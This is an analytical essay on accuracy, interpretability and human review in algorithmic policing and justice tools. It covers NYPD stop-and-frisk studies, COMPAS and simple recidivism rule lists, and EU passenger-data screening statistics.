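On 4 March 2013, with the *Floyd* trial about to begin, the plaintiffs asked the court to require a narrative section on the form, which they had wanted for ten years. The next day the department's chief of patrol, James Hall, sent a memo to the commanders of all patrol units. It required officers to write the details of each stop in their activity logs and to give their supervisors a photocopy of the reasons after each shift.

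Jonathan Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, used the sudden change to estimate the order's effect. His method, an interrupted time series, compares stops before and after a known date to detect a jump on that date. The estimate is valid only if nothing else affecting the success rate changed on the same day. That is plausible because crime patterns and the make-up of a police force of more than 30,000 don't usually change overnight, but it would be hard to believe over a month or a year.

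Mummolo analyzed about 830,000 stops for suspected weapon possession from 2008 to 2015. Before the order requiring officers to write down their reasons, about 3.5% of these stops found a weapon, and the rate had been steady for years. It jumped on the day of the order. Eight versions of his model, which allowed for different trends before and after that date, put the increase between 1 and 5 percentage points, and all eight estimates were statistically significant. When he used only stops close to the date, the estimates were similar but less certain. Even with the largest estimated increase, more than nine in ten weapon stops found no weapon.

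The success rate rose because officers made fewer stops. Weapon stops fell by about 108 a day in the simplest comparison, which uses the 100 days before the order and the 100 days after it. The other versions put the fall between 31 and 121 a day, and in three of the eight it was not statistically significant. The number of weapons found hardly changed. The simplest estimate is a rise of 0.4 a day, with a margin of error of about 1.6. If these figures are right, the roughly 100 stops a day that officers no longer made had been finding almost no weapons.

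Mummolo's interviews with six officers help explain this, though the sample is small and unrepresentative. Several officers took the memo to mean that supervisors were now looking for bad stops. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. Finding an illegal gun still brought prestige, so officers had good reason to keep making promising stops while dropping doubtful ones.

Department rules had long required officers to record the details of each stop, including their reasons, in their notebooks, although the plaintiffs said audits showed that many officers didn't. Supervisors had rarely looked at the entries unless someone complained or the case went to court. So the study is evidence for requiring written reasons that a superior will collect and may read, but it can't show how much writing them down alone would have achieved.

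The order did not visibly make error rates more equal between white and black suspects. In 2011 and 2012, according to Goel and colleagues, stops for suspected weapon possession found a weapon on 11% of white suspects and 2.5% of black suspects. Much of that gap came from heavy use of stops in particular places, especially public housing. But some of it remained when circumstances were the same, since the model predicted a rate of 3.8% for white suspects stopped in the same circumstances as the black suspects. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed such gaps, and some weak evidence that accuracy improved most in stops of white suspects and in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

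### The weapons officers stopped finding

Since a higher success rate could hide a rise in false negatives, the number of weapons found is a better measure. That number didn't change noticeably when the order took effect, but the more flexible versions of Mummolo's model are too imprecise to rule out a large drop. Their margins of error reach more than five weapons a day, and the police had been finding only about eight a day in late 2012.

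Over the following months and years, the number of weapons found fell sharply. Mummolo doesn't attribute this to the order, because too much else had changed by then, but he doesn't rule out a delayed effect. Goel and colleagues give stop counts and success rates for the last four months of 2012 and of 2013, which are enough to estimate the size of the fall.

| | Sept–Dec 2012 | Sept–Dec 2013 |
|---|---|---|
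| Weapon stops | 33,683 | 3,985 |
| Share that found a weapon | 3% | 11% |
| Weapons found (approx.) | 1,010 | 440 |
| Stops that found none (approx.) | 32,670 | 3,550 |

The police found about 570 fewer weapons than the year before, a drop of more than half. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true drop could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. If as many people carried weapons in both years, those 570 are new false negatives. The police also made about 29,000 fewer fruitless stops. Overall, they made roughly 43% as many productive stops as the year before and 11% as many fruitless ones.

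Because so few stops found a weapon, overall accuracy is no help in judging the change. Judging it means comparing the harm of a fruitless stop with the harm of a missed weapon. The police avoided about 51 fruitless stops for each weapon they missed, so the change was worthwhile unless missing a weapon is more than about 51 times as bad as stopping somebody who doesn't have one. Most of the weapons were knives. Guns made up about 12% of the weapons found between 2008 and 2012, and at that rate the police avoided more than 400 fruitless stops for each gun they missed.

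The harm of missing a weapon depends largely on whether the stops were preventing violence. Mummolo found no jump in homicides after the order, and the city's annual total stayed near its lowest level in decades, though it might have been lower still with more stops. In *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke (2023) studied the steep fall in stops after the start of the pandemic and the George Floyd protests in 2020, and found evidence that stops don't reduce crime, at least in the short run. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues did a cost-benefit analysis in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* and concluded that stops in New York and Nashville failed to achieve their stated public-safety goals. These findings make a ratio of 400 to one easier to accept, although a gun on the street is still dangerous.

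### Litigation, falling numbers and missing forms

Scheindlin had ruled against the city by September 2013, so the figures in the table can't be attributed to the order alone. Litigation also complicates the earlier results. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer called Hall's memo gamesmanship, while Hall testified that its timing was a coincidence. If the memo was a legal manoeuvre, that helps the study, because officers had no warning and couldn't adjust beforehand. But the trial ran from later in March until May, entirely within the 100 days after the order, and its publicity may also have made officers more careful. The publicity can't easily explain a jump on 5 March, before the trial began.

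A fall in the number of stops could also raise accuracy, even if officers wrote nothing down. If officers have some idea who is carrying a weapon, they will drop the least promising stops when they have to cut back. Abrams and colleagues found that success rates generally rose as stops fell in 2020. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) report in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* that frisks fell substantially between 2019 and 2023, and the share that found a gun rose in almost all the cities with data, though they warn that none of their findings are causal.

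Mummolo has a good reply for New York. Weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors relaxed their demands for large numbers, but the success rate stayed about the same. Officers became noticeably choosier only in March 2013. The evidence from 2020 still suggests that written reasons are only one of the things that can make officers select better. The order also explains little of the overall fall in stops, since Tebes and Fagan (2022), in *Stopped by the Police*, attribute a 95% reduction to a reform in 2012.

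The most awkward possibility is that officers changed their paperwork more than their behaviour. Even before the order, they didn't complete a form for every stop, and an officer who wanted to look accurate could have left out unsuccessful stops. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop was riskier than reporting an unsuccessful one, especially in a city full of cameras. He also looked separately at uniformed officers, who made about 70% of the stops and whose names were visible to anyone who wanted to complain. The jump was nearly identical for them.

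There is strong evidence that officers didn't relabel failed weapon stops as something else. Relabelling should have increased stops for other suspected crimes, but those stops fell. The argument against hidden stops rests mostly on officers' incentives, and Mummolo concedes that he can't completely rule such stops out.

Success rates kept climbing until the end of 2015, but it is doubtful whether later figures measure the same kind of suspicion. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) counts 34,009 pedestrian stops in data for 2018 to 2020, and 62% of them followed a 911 call, so a member of the public had been suspicious before the officer was. The later studies examine other changes in policing, so they don't settle how large the effect of the March 2013 order was. Mummolo himself wanted other police departments to test similar orders experimentally.

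### A score officers could add up in their heads

Officers on the street can't work through 7,705 variables, and Goel and colleagues doubted that police departments would adopt a model nobody could understand. So they built a much simpler one from the 18 specific circumstances on the form, the precinct, and whether the stop was in public housing, on public transport or elsewhere. They did not allow any circumstance to lower the score, and they rounded the weights to whole numbers. The final model used three circumstances. A suspicious object scores 3 points, while sights and sounds of criminal activity and a suspicious bulge score 1 point each. An officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches the threshold for the area.

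"Furtive movements" and "high crime area" received no points. The thresholds were generally higher in high-crime areas, so officers there needed more evidence than elsewhere, whereas treating the neighbourhood as a reason for suspicion would mean they needed less. Goel and colleagues suggest that signs such as a suspicious object may be less predictive in those areas, or that officers there are quicker to call an object suspicious.

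Using the full model, police could have found half of all the weapons by making only the most promising 6% of stops. With the short, readable score, they would have needed to make 8%. Since 3% of all stops found a weapon, about one in four of the stops chosen by the full model would have found one, compared with slightly fewer than one in five of those chosen by the short score. The short score would thus have required about a third more stops to find the same number of weapons, or roughly 5,800 extra stops over the two years. This is a real loss, but small compared with the 288,158 weapon stops police made.

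The score is less transparent than it looks, because much of its accuracy comes from using different thresholds in different areas. It performed considerably worse when the researchers used a single threshold for the whole city. An officer can easily follow the addition, but can't tell from it why a suspicious bulge meets the threshold in one precinct and not in the next.

Both models also depend on what officers wrote after the stop. An officer who has just found a knife may be more likely to tick "suspicious object" than one who has found a phone. If that happened often, both models would be less accurate on the street than they appear in the recorded data. Officers who learned that the box was worth 3 points might also tick it more often, and Goel and colleagues expect any such rule to need periodic updates as behaviour changes.

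The two models also cannot pick out new suspects, because the data cover only people whom officers had already decided to stop. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) notes that these people are not representative of the city's population, partly because patrol levels differ by area. Goel and colleagues would therefore have the officer choose a suspect as usual and then use the formula to decide whether to make the stop. This reverses the usual roles in human review, since the officer raises the suspicion and the formula screens out weak cases.

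The formula was better than the officers at screening out stops that were unlikely to find a weapon. In the last four months of 2013, with the order in force and the city facing a judgment against it, officers found a weapon in 11% of weapon stops. Goel and colleagues estimate that the same number of stops, chosen by the full model, would have found a weapon 17% of the time, for a total of about 680 weapons instead of 440.

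## Recidivism scores and whether a readable model predicts worse

The three-circumstance score for New York street stops needed about a third more stops than the full model to find the same number of weapons. If readable models usually lose that much accuracy, the loss matters a lot in criminal courts, where judges consult risk scores when they decide whom to detain. A defendant may never learn how his score was calculated.

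### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, sells a set of risk scores called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reported that COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. Its main score rates, from 1 to 10, the risk that a person will commit any new crime within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores draw on up to 137 facts, some from the criminal record and others from questions such as how often the person has barely enough money to get by. The company keeps the formula secret.

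Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin for attempting to flee the police, after COMPAS had rated him a high risk. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016), he appealed on the ground that the formula's secrecy violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which lets judges consider the scores at sentencing if they observe the court's cautions. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the scores must now carry warnings about their limitations. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the vendor, equivant, stresses that the score had not decided the matter, because the sentencing judge said that other, independent factors supported it. If the judge would have made the same decision without the score, COMPAS made that decision neither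 more nor less accurate.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Loomis was in effect asking for a model he could read, but the court instead required a written warning to accompany risk scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring, would have required a court that considers a risk score to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. Her requirement would still leave the formula secret.

Northpointe keeps the COMPAS formula secret, so nobody outside the company knows how complicated it is. It may be a fairly simple sum. Comparing COMPAS with a readable model therefore tests whether courts gain any accuracy by accepting a secret formula. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether complicated models in general predict better.

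### Four lines instead of 137 facts

The best-known comparison is in Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which tested COMPAS against a simple linear formula with two inputs, the defendant's age and number of prior convictions. The two performed almost equally well. Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise did as well as COMPAS, but that result has generalised less well. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues found nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets.

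Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already matched COMPAS without any arithmetic. They used records of 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their program searches for the best possible list of if-then rules and proves that it has found it. To keep the list short, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts errors on the training data by at least half a percentage point. It most often produced this:

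1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues tested such lists ten times, each time on a tenth of the records, which the program had not seen. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one test to the next, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either method is more accurate. An even shorter list, using only age and prior convictions, did about as well.

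Neither the rule list nor COMPAS predicts very well. About 46% of these people faced a new charge, so a court that predicted no new charge for anyone would have been right 54% of the time. Each tool makes roughly a quarter fewer errors than that court would have made.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors the models make. Both had higher false positive rates for black defendants (more people wrongly predicted to reoffend) and higher false negative rates for white defendants. The rule list doesn't mention race, and the program never used race when Angelino and colleagues included it as an input. They point instead to age and criminal record, since black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The readable model still reproduced the disparity, but it made the likely source easier to see.

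The same paper reports that eight other methods, including some opaque ones, did no better than the rule list in Broward County. This is probably weak evidence that readable models predict as well as opaque ones, because the opaque methods received only the same 13 yes-or-no facts about age, sex and record. A complicated model has little chance to show an advantage with so few inputs. The COMPAS result is more telling, because COMPAS had far more information and still did no better than the rule list.

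Angelino and colleagues also wrote rule lists for the New York weapon stops. One of them predicts a weapon if the officer reported a suspicious object or made the stop on public transport, and otherwise predicts none. The lists found at least 40% of the weapons, and some found more than half, using well under a quarter of the stops. The points score of Goel and colleagues, with one threshold for the whole city, needed over 30% of the stops to match the best of them. But the lists and the points score are both readable models. The full model found half the weapons in 6% of stops, on a slightly different set of records. A short list would have to approach that figure before anyone could say that its readability did not reduce its accuracy.

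### Kentucky, and degrees of readability

A better test gives every method plenty of people and plenty of facts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, had records of 250,778 people from Kentucky and 1,954 from Broward County, with about 40 facts on each. They measured AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. (The full New York weapon model had an AUC of 0.83.)

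| AUC for any reoffending within two years | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an opaque model | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive Stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| RiskSLIM points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment, in use in courts | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not compared |

XGBoost adds up the outputs of a hundred or more small decision trees. In Broward County it did no better than the best readable model, but scores there varied by about 0.02 from one test to the next, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. In Kentucky, scores varied by only 0.003 or 0.004. XGBoost scored highest there on all twelve of the predictions Wang and colleagues tried (six kinds of crime over two periods), but never beat the best readable model by more than 0.015. For any reoffending within two years, it ranked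 759 pairs in 1,000 correctly, compared with 751 for the Explainable Boosting Machine.

Eight pairs in a thousand is a small loss of accuracy, but the resulting model is a set of charts, one for each fact about the defendant and some for pairs of facts, which a judge can inspect on a screen by moving a mouse over them. The Additive Stumps model asks 28 yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a weight, such as 0.3577 for having been in prison before. An expert could go through either model and notice anything absurd in it, but neither is simple enough for a judge to work out in court.

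The RiskSLIM table is easy to follow. For Kentucky it gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and a third for at least five. The total converts to a probability of reoffending by the formula 1/(1 + e^(2 − score)), so no points means 12%, one point 27%, two points 50% and three points 73%. Readers can also easily see the table's flaw, which is that a man of 19 and a man of 60 with the same number of arrests get the same score. When comparing people who reoffended with people who did not, the table ranked 708 pairs in 1,000 correctly. Its improvement over chance was about a fifth smaller than XGBoost's.

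In Kentucky, models that a reader could follow with time and some training predicted almost as well as unreadable ones, but models simple enough to add up in one's head predicted noticeably worse. The Public Safety Assessment, a published points scheme that Kentucky's courts were already using, did about as badly as the RiskSLIM table.

Researchers disagree about which models are readable. Wang and colleagues class ordinary logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, as a method people can't interpret, because the sum may have too many terms. Other researchers treat it as the standard example of a readable model. The claim that readable models "do as well" therefore depends on which models count as readable. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both the Kentucky study and the rule-list paper, and both papers argue for readable models in the courts, but that is no reason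 to doubt the numbers.

Moving a model to a new place worsened its predictions more than making it readable did. When Wang and colleagues trained models in Broward County and tested them in Kentucky, AUC on the same task fell by about 0.05 to 0.12. Part of that drop may come from differences in the records, since recidivism meant any new charge in Broward but only a conviction in Kentucky. Even so, a county choosing a risk score should probably worry first about whether it was fitted to local people.

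### Why so many models tie

Predictions based on 137 facts do no better than those based on two or three, partly because nobody observes reoffending directly. Courts observe charges and convictions, so a person who commits a burglary and isn't caught is counted as not having reoffended. Whether someone faces a new charge also depends on where the police patrol and on events after the prediction, which a model can't learn from the person's file.

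A made-up example shows how yes-or-no accuracy can hide what a more complicated model has learned. Suppose half of all defendants have long records and a 70% chance of a new charge, and the other half have short records and a 30% chance. The best yes-or-no prediction is yes for the first group and no for the second, which is right 70% of the time. Now suppose a complicated model uses a hundred further facts to divide each group in half, and correctly finds that the four quarters have chances of 75%, 65%, 35% and 25%. Its accuracy is still 70%, because the new facts don't move anyone across the 50% line.

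AUC does reflect the improvement, rising from 0.70 to 0.725, because the complicated model can rank people within each half. A similar effect may explain why the Broward accuracy figures looked about equal while the Kentucky rankings showed a small, steady gap.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) draws a hopeful conclusion from such ties. If many different methods reach about the same accuracy, there must be a large class of models that are nearly as good as the best one, and some members of it may be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and researchers now call the class itself the Rashomon set. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, gives the definition. Let L(h) be the loss of a model h, roughly the amount of error it makes, and let h* be the model with the lowest loss. The set contains every model for which

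L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where ε is the extra loss one is prepared to accept. Insisting on a readable model can never lower the minimum loss, because it only takes options away. It raises the loss by more than ε only if the Rashomon set contains no readable model.

The size of ε is a choice, and much of the disagreement about readability is about how large it should be. If we measure loss as lost AUC, an ε of 0.01 is enough to include the Explainable Boosting Machine in the Kentucky set, while the points table needs an ε of just over 0.05. The theory doesn't guarantee that the set will contain a simple model for a given ε. Even if it does, finding that model can be a hard computing problem, which is why Angelino and colleagues built a special program to search for rule lists.

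Equally good models can classify the same person differently. In three of the ten tests, the rule-list program produced a version with one more line, which predicted a new charge for anyone aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior convictions. A 24-year-old man with two convictions is a bad risk under this list but a good risk under the more common, shorter one. Both lists give a clear reason, and the accuracy figures give no basis for choosing between them. Loomis might at least have been able to argue with a rule like that, which he could not do with COMPAS.

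### When the extra detail pays

A readable model can predict as well as a complex one if a few facts carry most of the information, but that isn't always the case. Software that compares faces or looks for knives in X-rays works from pixels, and no short list of rules about individual pixels could do either task. Many weak signals can also add up when there are enough cases to learn from, as they did to a modest extent in Kentucky.

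Detail matters more when an agency can act on only a few cases. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) mention a mental health team that could reach only 200 people at a time and a housing team that could inspect about 300 buildings a month. They warn that choosing a model by accuracy or AUC will not give such an agency the best one, because it needs high precision among the cases at the top of its list. In the made-up example, the two models tied on accuracy. But if the court could detain only a quarter of the defendants, the simple model would leave it to pick them at random from the half with long records, and 70% of those detained would have gone on to a new charge. With the complicated model, the court could pick the quarter at highest risk, and 75% would have.

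Coarse scores can also be unfair to the people they lump together. The 60-year-old in Kentucky with five old arrests gets the same 73% as a 19-year-old with five recent ones, and if age lowers his real risk, as it generally does, then he pays for the simplicity of the table. A more detailed model could treat him better and be more accurate as well. (Wang and colleagues did find that the RiskSLIM scores meant about the same thing for black and white defendants, and for men and women, so the lumping didn't obviously fall on one of those groups.)

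The most useful attempt to measure the value of the extra detail comes from outside criminal justice. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used national records to predict which Danish students would complete their degrees. Because the state was about to cut university intake by 10%, they asked what would happen if each programme rejected the 10% of its students that a model ranked lowest. A false positive here is a rejected student who would have graduated.

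Ranking students by grade average and programme gave an AUC of up to 64.6%. Logistic regression, using more detail about the same grades, reached 68.5%. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, reached 69.6% by processing each student's grades as a sequence. Most of the gain came from using any fitted model. More complex models did not always do better, since an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, reached only 67.4%. Giving the simpler models everything on file, including family background, raised their AUC by up to 1.2 points, about as much as switching to the transformer.

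Nielsen and colleagues estimate that a gain of 1.1 points would mean 136 more graduates and another $31 million for Denmark each year. By the same method, even logistic regression would bring in $86 million a year more than the existing rankings. These estimates are rough because they depend on assumptions about what a degree is worth and on students not changing their choices in response. Still, they show that a small gain can matter when a state applies it to a whole population.

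Nielsen and colleagues expect the scheme to cost $16.6 million a year. They attribute $15.6 million of that, half of what they expect the transformer to add, to people overriding the model and making its ranking worse. This is an estimate for a scheme nobody has run, but it treats overrides as the break-even rule would, as decisions that can do more harm than good. Overrides are also harder to judge one at a time here than in a search for weapons, because places are limited and moving one applicant up pushes another out.

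University admission counts as a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency and human oversight. Nielsen and colleagues think logistic regression could meet these requirements. They are unsure about the transformer, because the available methods for explaining its outputs can give inconsistent results and may not reflect how the model produced those outputs. Denmark might therefore have to give up the last $31 million to use a model it could defend.

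### Mistakes a reader can catch

The comparisons so far test each model on tidy records after the event. Fazelpour's main objection to the usual claim of a trade-off between readability and accuracy is that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Giving up a little accuracy in the model may make those decisions more accurate.

A readable model can help its builders notice a fault before it goes into use. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe systems that predict which police officers are likely to be involved in misconduct or unjustified force. Departments may take a long time to rule on an incident. If the builders train the model on finished files, it can learn from rulings that would not exist yet at the time of prediction, and it will look far better in testing than in use. A builder who can see which inputs the model relies on has a good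 chance of spotting this fault, which high measured accuracy would otherwise hide.

Post-hoc explanations are a riskier way to learn how a model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, based partly, as Wang and colleagues describe it, on a simple model it had fitted to the COMPAS scores. Race mattered in the simple model even after allowing for age and criminal history, so the reporters inferred that it mattered in COMPAS. That doesn't follow, because if COMPAS uses age in a way that a straight line can't capture, the simple model may use race to make up the difference. Wang and colleagues cite later work that found no sign that COMPAS depends on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. ProPublica also reported that the false positive rate was higher for black defendants, a claim about the results that didn't depend on any explanation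 of the formula.

A judge can also see from a points table what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest that a court might take off three points for completed drug treatment, to offset four points for old drug arrests. The table partly solves the problem of the officer who counts a tenant's weapons conviction twice, because a judge can check whether it already includes a fact. But the table can't show whether the judge's adjustment improves the score.

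Clerical errors are another problem. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, many of which nobody can check, and Wang and colleagues report that data entry errors appear to be common. Shorter models leave less room for such errors but don't eliminate them. According to Angelino and colleagues, courts have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, which has nine published factors, in serious criminal cases, and one such error led to a lawsuit. A defence lawyer with the client's record can recalculate that score in a few minutes, but with COMPAS the lawyer can check only the answers entered, not the calculation.

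## European passenger screening, where the law demands both readable criteria and human review

Eric Loomis wanted a risk score he could read, but the Wisconsin court required only a written warning about the score. European airline passengers have stronger protection, at least in law. In June 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the software that screens them must use criteria officials have set in advance, and that a person must check every match before the police receive it.

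The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) arose from a Belgian challenge to the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. Under this 2016 law, airlines hand over booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU. Irion notes in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* (2022) that this was the second time the court had tested a passenger-data scheme against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

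### From booking to match

A passenger name record includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. The airline sends it to a national passenger information unit, which in Germany is part of the federal criminal police. The unit's software can then make two different comparisons.

Passenger screening can compare a traveller's record with databases of people and objects the police are looking for. Germany uses its national police database and the Schengen Information System, which European police forces share. A match of this kind is a claim about identity, for example that the Anna Schmidt in seat 14C is the Anna Schmidt in the database.

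The unit can also compare the record with pre-determined criteria, which the Germans call patterns. According to the European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), these are meant to find people involved in crime whom the police don't yet know about. *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, a written answer from the German federal government to members of parliament, describes how officials make them. A police or customs authority sends the unit a list of features that raise or lower suspicion, based on what it knows about how particular offenders travel. The unit turns the list into a search. It sometimes uses stored passenger data to narrow the features so that fewer people match, but in 2022 no pattern was based on passenger data alone.

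The Court of Justice of the European Union requires screening criteria to include features that lower suspicion as well as features that raise it, partly because it thinks this makes the criteria more reliable. Andrew Sokolow's cash ticket, short stay and lack of checked luggage would have made a plausible pattern. Justice Stevens's question about the Super Bowl shows why such a pattern also needs features that lower suspicion.

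Under the directive, when the software finds a match, an official in the unit must review it individually before passing it on to the police. The police then make their own decision, and they may not take any step that significantly affects the passenger solely because of the automated result.

### Two objections to machine learning

The court gave two reasons for keeping self-learning systems out of this process. The first is that criteria aren't "pre-determined" if a system can change them, or the weight it gives them, "without human intervention or review".

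The second concerns opacity. The court reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program matched a passenger, the individual review may become redundant. The passenger may also lose any effective way to challenge the result in court, particularly on grounds of discrimination.

These objections exclude different systems. The first would exclude a points table that recalculated its own weights every night, even though anyone could read it. The second would probably exclude the XGBoost model from Kentucky, which the first would allow because the model was trained once and then left alone. Commentators have interpreted the passage differently. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* treats it as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. According to another article on Verfassungsblog (2023), the passage is ambiguous and may allow machine learning to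 set the criteria under very strict conditions. If a program found a short rule list, and an official read and approved it before using it, the list would seem to meet both objections. The Kentucky results suggest that such a list might predict only slightly worse than an opaque model, or noticeably worse if it had to be very short.

The court offered no evidence that reviewers do worse with opaque matches. The argument that they do is weak for database matches, because an official can compare dates of birth and passport numbers without knowing how the software paired the records. It is much stronger for pattern matches, where the official gets a stranger's booking and a claim that it looks suspicious. Unless he knows which features produced the match, he can't check whether the data behind them were right or whether there is an innocent explanation.

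Readable criteria don't give the human reviewer new information. To tell true matches from false ones, the reviewer still needs information the criteria didn't use, such as a record of the passenger's earlier trips.

### Wrong five times in six

The court said that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people the software identified were incorrect matches. If the reviewers were right, the software's precision before review was at most 17%.

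The figure is rough because it comes from a working document in which the European Commission (2020) warned that the underlying national statistics were "not fully standardised". The court concluded that so many false positives, along with possible false negatives, limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime. It upheld the directive anyway, noting that automated screening had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. It added that the system's suitability "essentially depends on" the human check working properly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the outcome regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022).

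When precision is this low, the break-even rule is easy to satisfy. Suppose the software produces 600 matches, of which 100 are right. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each would reject 250 false matches and 50 true ones, raising the number of correct decisions from 100 to 300. At 80% precision, the same coin toss did great damage. So a fall in total errors can't show that the review is working in the sense the court had in mind. That depends on who the 50 rejected true matches were, and whether missing one of them is more than five times as bad as acting on a false match, as it plainly would be if he was on his way to carry out an attack.

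Wahl, summarising the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) for the journal eucrim, reports the Commission's view that the system was finding high-risk passengers without troubling honest ones, since only a small fraction of passengers' data went to the police for examination. That fraction would be even smaller if the system flagged nobody, so it doesn't show whether the system flags the right passengers.

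### Germany, from match to arrest

German figures cover later stages of passenger screening because members of parliament from the party Die Linke keep asking for them. The table uses the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). A case is all the automatic matches for one passenger on one flight.

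| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases confirmed on review and passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Passed on because of an alert for an object | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Wanted person found and action taken | 10,426 | 12,819 |

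Reviewers confirmed 42% of cases in 2024 and 41% in 2025. If the reviewers made no mistakes, these percentages are the precision before review. They are much higher than the European figure for 2018 and 2019, but the two may not count the same thing. For 2023, the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* counts every automatic match separately, even when several concern the same passenger and flight. Dividing the confirmed cases by those matches gives about 18%. Comparing that figure with the 42% for 2024 would misleadingly suggest that the software had improved greatly.

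Precision after review is harder to calculate because it requires knowing what the police found. About three-quarters of the cases passed on in 2025 concerned objects, such as travel documents, and the government has no analysis of what came of them. That leaves about 24,200 other cases. In 12,819 of these, or 53%, officers met the passenger and confirmed that he was the person the police were looking for. This percentage depends on the government counting object cases in the same way as the rest. It probably understates how often the reviewers were right, since some passengers book a flight and never board it.

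Across all cases in 2025, between 5% and 36% were correct before review, and between 13% and 89% of those that reviewers passed on were correct. The low figures apply if every object case was a mistake, and the high figures if none was. All these figures count passengers who never turned up as errors and assume that reviewers rejected no true match. On that assumption, review multiplied the share of correct cases by about two and a half.

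"Correct" is also a weaker standard here than it was for the homes with weapons, because it means only that the police found the person named in the database. That person may not have done anything wrong, since alerts can cover witnesses and possible victims as well as suspects. Of the 12,819 actions in 2025, 5,408 were open checks, 2,848 served to find out where somebody was living or staying, 2,549 were discreet checks or observation, 1,556 rested on an alert for arrest, and 458 were refusals of entry.

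### What the figures leave out

These data cannot show how many true matches the reviewers rejected, because the government reports no later outcomes for the 146,636 cases they did not confirm in 2025. Every number in the table would be the same if reviewers had let no false match through but had wrongly discarded one true match in five. Precision before review would then have been 51% instead of 41%, and reviewers would have lost about 25,000 true matches.

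The data also cannot show how many offenders the software failed to match, because the figures include no sample of the more than 176 million passengers in 2025 who produced no case. The court mentioned false negatives only as a possibility.

The gap is worst for the patterns, which produced less than 2% of the cases in 2025. The government doesn't say how many of those cases the reviewers confirmed or what the police then found, and the list of actions covers only alerts in the police databases. The court's concern about opaque criteria therefore applies to a part of the system with no published precision, either before or after review.

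A pattern has to be extremely narrow to be useful. One that wrongly matched one innocent passenger in 10,000 would produce nearly 17,700 false cases a year, almost four times as many cases as all the German patterns produced in 2025. The authorities seem to be keeping their patterns narrow. They had 56 running in May 2024 and 83 in October 2025, yet pattern cases fell by about a third from 2024 to 2025. Narrower patterns presumably also miss more offenders, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

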